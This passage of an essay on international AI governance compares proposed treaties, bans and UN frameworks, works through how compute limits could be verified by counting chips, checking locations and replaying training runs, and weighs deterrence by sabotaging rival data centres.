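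Common standards would create that obligation. The American government already has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Tanner and colleagues, but developers take part voluntarily. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to export chips to those countries. Outsiders would thus face the kind of external penalty that Nordhaus wants for climate policy. The scheme resembles civil aviation, where the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding flights to the US if that country's safety oversight falls short.

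#### A treaty with a conditional pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a treaty based on a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. Developers above the threshold would have to let auditors examine their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

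This design helps when countries disagree about the danger. Suppose two countries would each lose 40 units from a pause. One thinks there is a 5% chance that auditors will ever order one, and the other thinks 50%. The optimistic country's expected loss from signing is only 2 units, which it might accept to reassure its rival. But if auditors do order a pause, it loses the full 40 and has a strong incentive to dispute their findings. The treaty therefore needs tests that both sides accept in advance, and penalties that still work when the losses are large.

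#### A ban

Other proposals would stop the most dangerous AI development immediately. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, left the details to governments.

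The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligence likely to cause extinction, sets out detailed terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft prohibits using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, well below what developers use for their leading models. It also requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and restricts research that would make training more efficient. The United States and China would lead the coalition. If other measures failed, members could sabotage or attack a project that broke the rules.

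Nations give up the most under a ban, so they have the greatest temptation to cheat or stay out. But a ban is easier to check than a conditional treaty, because inspectors only have to find out whether forbidden training is taking place. Under a conditional treaty, they also have to judge whether a model is safe, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

#### A framework centred on the United Nations

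Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want the United Nations to lead on AI governance, with developing countries fully represented. They argue that separate national and regional efforts are fragmenting the rules, and that no country can escape the effects of AI developed elsewhere. This approach would give a say to the many people who share the risk but have no leading developer in their country. It would also make strict limits harder to agree on, given how governments ranked their priorities before the Geneva meeting. In September 2025 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI by international bodies, so a UN framework would for now not include the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

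These proposals could be stages of one process. The two powers could begin with research on verification, agree on common tests, and add a conditional pause once they trusted the results. The UN panel could provide evidence throughout. Those who expect superintelligence within a few years reject this gradual approach because they think there is no time for it.

### Do states already have a legal duty to act?

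Druzin and colleagues argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. They cite the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. It holds that when harm could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay prevention. They also argue that the right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Because experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero, and extinction is irreversible, they conclude that states must act to reduce that risk.

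Several steps in this argument are open to challenge. Lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, and the United States has long denied that it is a binding rule. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The principle also sets no standard for how much regulation is enough, and strict rules might delay medical advances that would save lives.

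Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce against the countries that matter most. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another country could not simply sue them there for neglecting the duty. National courts can sometimes do more. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level. A similar ruling on AI is most likely in countries with strong courts and no leading developer. The legal argument may therefore be more useful for pressuring governments than for compelling them, because a smaller country can use it to describe another's recklessness as a wrong against the smaller country's people.

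### The 2026 calls to slow down together

In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law to bring about the slowdown but opposed a general pause.

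| | Asked of companies | Asked of one government | Asked of several governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No specific limits | The United States should support an international effort | Develop tools for controlling the pace |
| Amodei's November plan | Assess risks, admit outside testers and evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Make these steps compulsory and take the power to block risky training | Outside the scope of the proposed law |

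The waiting period would slow a fast developer more than a slow one. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months and slow its progress by a third. If AI research assistants had cut the cycle to two months, the same wait would lengthen it to five and slow progress by 60%. The rule would therefore slow progress most when automated research was speeding it up, which is when the rule's supporters most want time to test.

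A national law would not bind foreign developers. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead over a rival that did not wait. The law could still be a useful first step, because it would create the evaluators and legal powers that an international agreement would need. The employees' letter concerns the tools that would let several countries slow down together.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, often by adding costs that smaller competitors can't afford. If testing costs $50 million a model, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of it to test one model, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

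AI companies have a real incentive to seek regulatory capture, but their support for regulation does not prove that this is their motive. A company that sincerely feared a disaster would also ask the government to restrain everyone, because its competitors would pass it if it slowed down alone. The details of a law are better evidence of motive than who supports it. Capture would be a poor explanation for a law that exempted small developers and let the government choose the evaluators, but a good one for a law that let the largest companies write their own tests.

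### How an agreement could be checked

Governments will not restrain themselves for long unless they can find out whether their rivals are doing the same. A direct ban on dangerous AI would be ideal, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this impossible for now, because people understand the dangers too poorly to define them. It proposes checking instead for large training runs, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Inspectors would first exclude equipment that could not support a large run, such as personal computers, and then check what the rest was doing.

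The size of the run determines how hard it is to hide. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days.

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
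| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

The largest of these training runs uses as much electricity as a city, while the smallest needs 36 ordinary AI servers, which would fit in a large room. Satellites and electricity meters can help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations, but enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ depends on tracking the chips themselves.

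| What inspectors count | How they observe it | What they could miss | Does the method exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and customs records, serial numbers, location checks | Smuggled chips and secret production | Records do; location checks are new |
| Data centres | Satellite images, visits, informants | Small sites, or sites inside other buildings | Yes |
| Energy | Grid records, heat images | Private generators and sites that resemble other industries | Yes |
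| Training runs | Computer logs, repeating part of the work | Runs on unknown chips, or disguised as ordinary use | Mostly in research |

#### Counting chips

New chips are fairly easy to count at the factory. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. China also makes AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

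Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. An American supply-chain initiative may improve the records. Tanner and colleagues describe plans for a platform to certify the origin of semiconductors and speed up their shipment, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. The platform's purpose is commercial and strategic, but inspectors checking an AI agreement would need much the same information.

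Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer nearby sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that returns within two thousandths of a second must have come from within 300 kilometres. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Nvidia has developed location software that uses response times in this way. The method would work as a treaty check only if nobody could extract the secret key and put it in another device.

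Small errors in a large count can be dangerous. If a country has a million H100s and inspectors can account for 98% of them, 20,000 are missing. These could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 145 days if they were gathered in one place.

#### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip they know about. If 1% of a country's declared chips are working on a forbidden run, and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one is

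1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A sample of the same size is enough whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million, but it provides no information about chips the country has not declared.

To recognise a forbidden training run, inspectors need evidence of what each chip has been calculating. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the training data and methods. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they get the same snapshots. A developer would find it very hard to invent a record afterwards that reproduced them.

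Nobody has yet shown that a system for verifying AI agreements works at full scale between hostile states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and interviews and protection for whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so a state trying to cheat would have to defeat several of them. If six independent checks each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. Much of the hardware still has to be built and tested against determined attackers.

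### Comparison with nuclear and chemical inspections

Nuclear inspectors also control a weapon by tracking an ingredient. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly enough for one bomb. These amounts are far smaller than a warehouse of AI chips, but nuclear material is easier to detect because it is radioactive and enrichment plants shed particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth. Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's appearance whether it is used for forbidden training or to run a shopping website.

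AI models are also easier to copy than plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Every batch of plutonium is difficult to make, but a thief who steals a trained model can duplicate it at almost no cost. An AI agreement therefore has to stop developers from training forbidden models and protect permitted ones from theft.

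Inspections of declared sites have missed secret ones. Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared facilities. After the programme was discovered, governments negotiated an additional protocol that gave the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access, including to undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site at short notice. But no member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and might invite retaliation. An AI treaty would do better to make some surprise inspections routine, so that they would not imply an accusation.

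The closest precedent for a compute threshold may be a limit on nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground tests above 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure an explosion. In 1988 each invited the other's scientists to test their instruments at its test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The treaty came into force in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of rivals working together on verification. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test monitoring devices on a few chips that held no secrets, before either government agreed to any limit.

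### Objections and replies

#### Rivals will cheat

Some countries would probably cheat on an AI agreement, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But verification only has to expose a secret project before it gains a dangerous lead, so it matters how long cheating takes. The table shows the chance of detection if each month's chance is independent of the others.

| Chance of detection each month | Three-month project | One-year project | Two-year project |
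|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 92% |
| 30% | 66% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

A country that has to build a hidden data centre before it can break an agreement will need a year or more and will probably fail to keep it secret, while one that already has hidden chips may need only a few months. An agreement is therefore easier to enforce if it begins before countries have large secret stocks of chips. The other members must also be willing to respond to violations they find, for example by cutting off the violator's supply of chips.

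#### Inspections would expose secrets

Inspecting data centres could expose military work or developers' methods, which are worth billions of dollars. Chemical inspectors deal with a similar problem through managed access, which lets a factory cover sensitive equipment if it shows in some other way that it is obeying the rules. For AI, a developer could give inspectors a hash, a short code calculated from its training records that reveals nothing useful about them. To check the records later, a sealed computer trusted by both sides would confirm that they match the hash and report only whether the training was legal.

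Both sides would have to trust that sealed computer. A rival might have tampered with its chips at the factory, and each government would want to inspect the design. The objection is correct for now, but the problem is partly an engineering one that research can reduce. Countries could also begin with counts of chips and data centres, which reveal much less.

#### Rules will fall behind the technology

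Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today will take about 290 in four and a half years. A fixed threshold would then permit the models it was meant to prevent, and a threshold lowered to keep pace would eventually cover equipment in thousands of ordinary businesses.

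Members could at least lower the threshold without negotiating a new treaty each time. If members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member. A similar rule for AI would keep the threshold up to date for some years, but it would not make small training runs easier to detect, so this kind of verification would work only for a time. A permanent agreement would need either limits on research into more efficient training, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, or safety methods good enough that small developers no longer posed a great danger.

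#### States disagree about the danger

A government that thinks the risk is tiny will see little reason to accept inspectors. The UN panel and joint testing can both produce better evidence, which could narrow disagreement about the risk. Governments can also agree for different reasons. One may fear losing control of AI, while another mainly fears that terrorists will use it or that its rival will win, and all might accept limits that applied to everyone.

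This works only for measures that serve several purposes. Nearly every government with models worth stealing wants to protect them, but stopping a profitable line of research appeals mainly to those who think it could be catastrophic. Even if no informed state would race towards near-certain disaster, Trump's statements in 2026 suggest that he either does not believe the danger is that great or thinks American law can contain it.

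### Deterrence instead of a treaty

If states cannot agree on limits, they might still restrain one another with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival close to dominating the world with AI, or to losing control of it, would sabotage the project. It might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation, because large data centres are easy to attack.

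Deterrence does not require countries to sign an agreement or trust a rival's promises. But it depends on judging how far a rival's AI development has progressed, which is much harder than noticing a nuclear attack. A country may act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war if it acts on a false alarm. The threat also encourages states to spread out or bury their data centres, which would make their progress harder to judge.

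Sabotage is a public good when a project endangers everyone. Suppose a country believes that a rival's project has a 10% chance of causing it 500 units of harm, and that sabotage would work half the time. Sabotage would then prevent 25 units of expected harm to that country, so it will not attack if it expects retaliation to cause it 30. Twenty other countries might each benefit as much from the attack, but each would rather let another country carry it out and suffer the retaliation. Deterrence is therefore also subject to free-riding, and it is most credible when one powerful state believes it has the most to lose.

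A threat and a treaty also depend on much of the same information. With chip counts and inspections, a worried government could find out whether its rival had crossed a line, and could try other steps before attacking, such as demanding a visit. Without them, it would have to rely on spies and satellite images, and might have only weeks to decide whether to attack.
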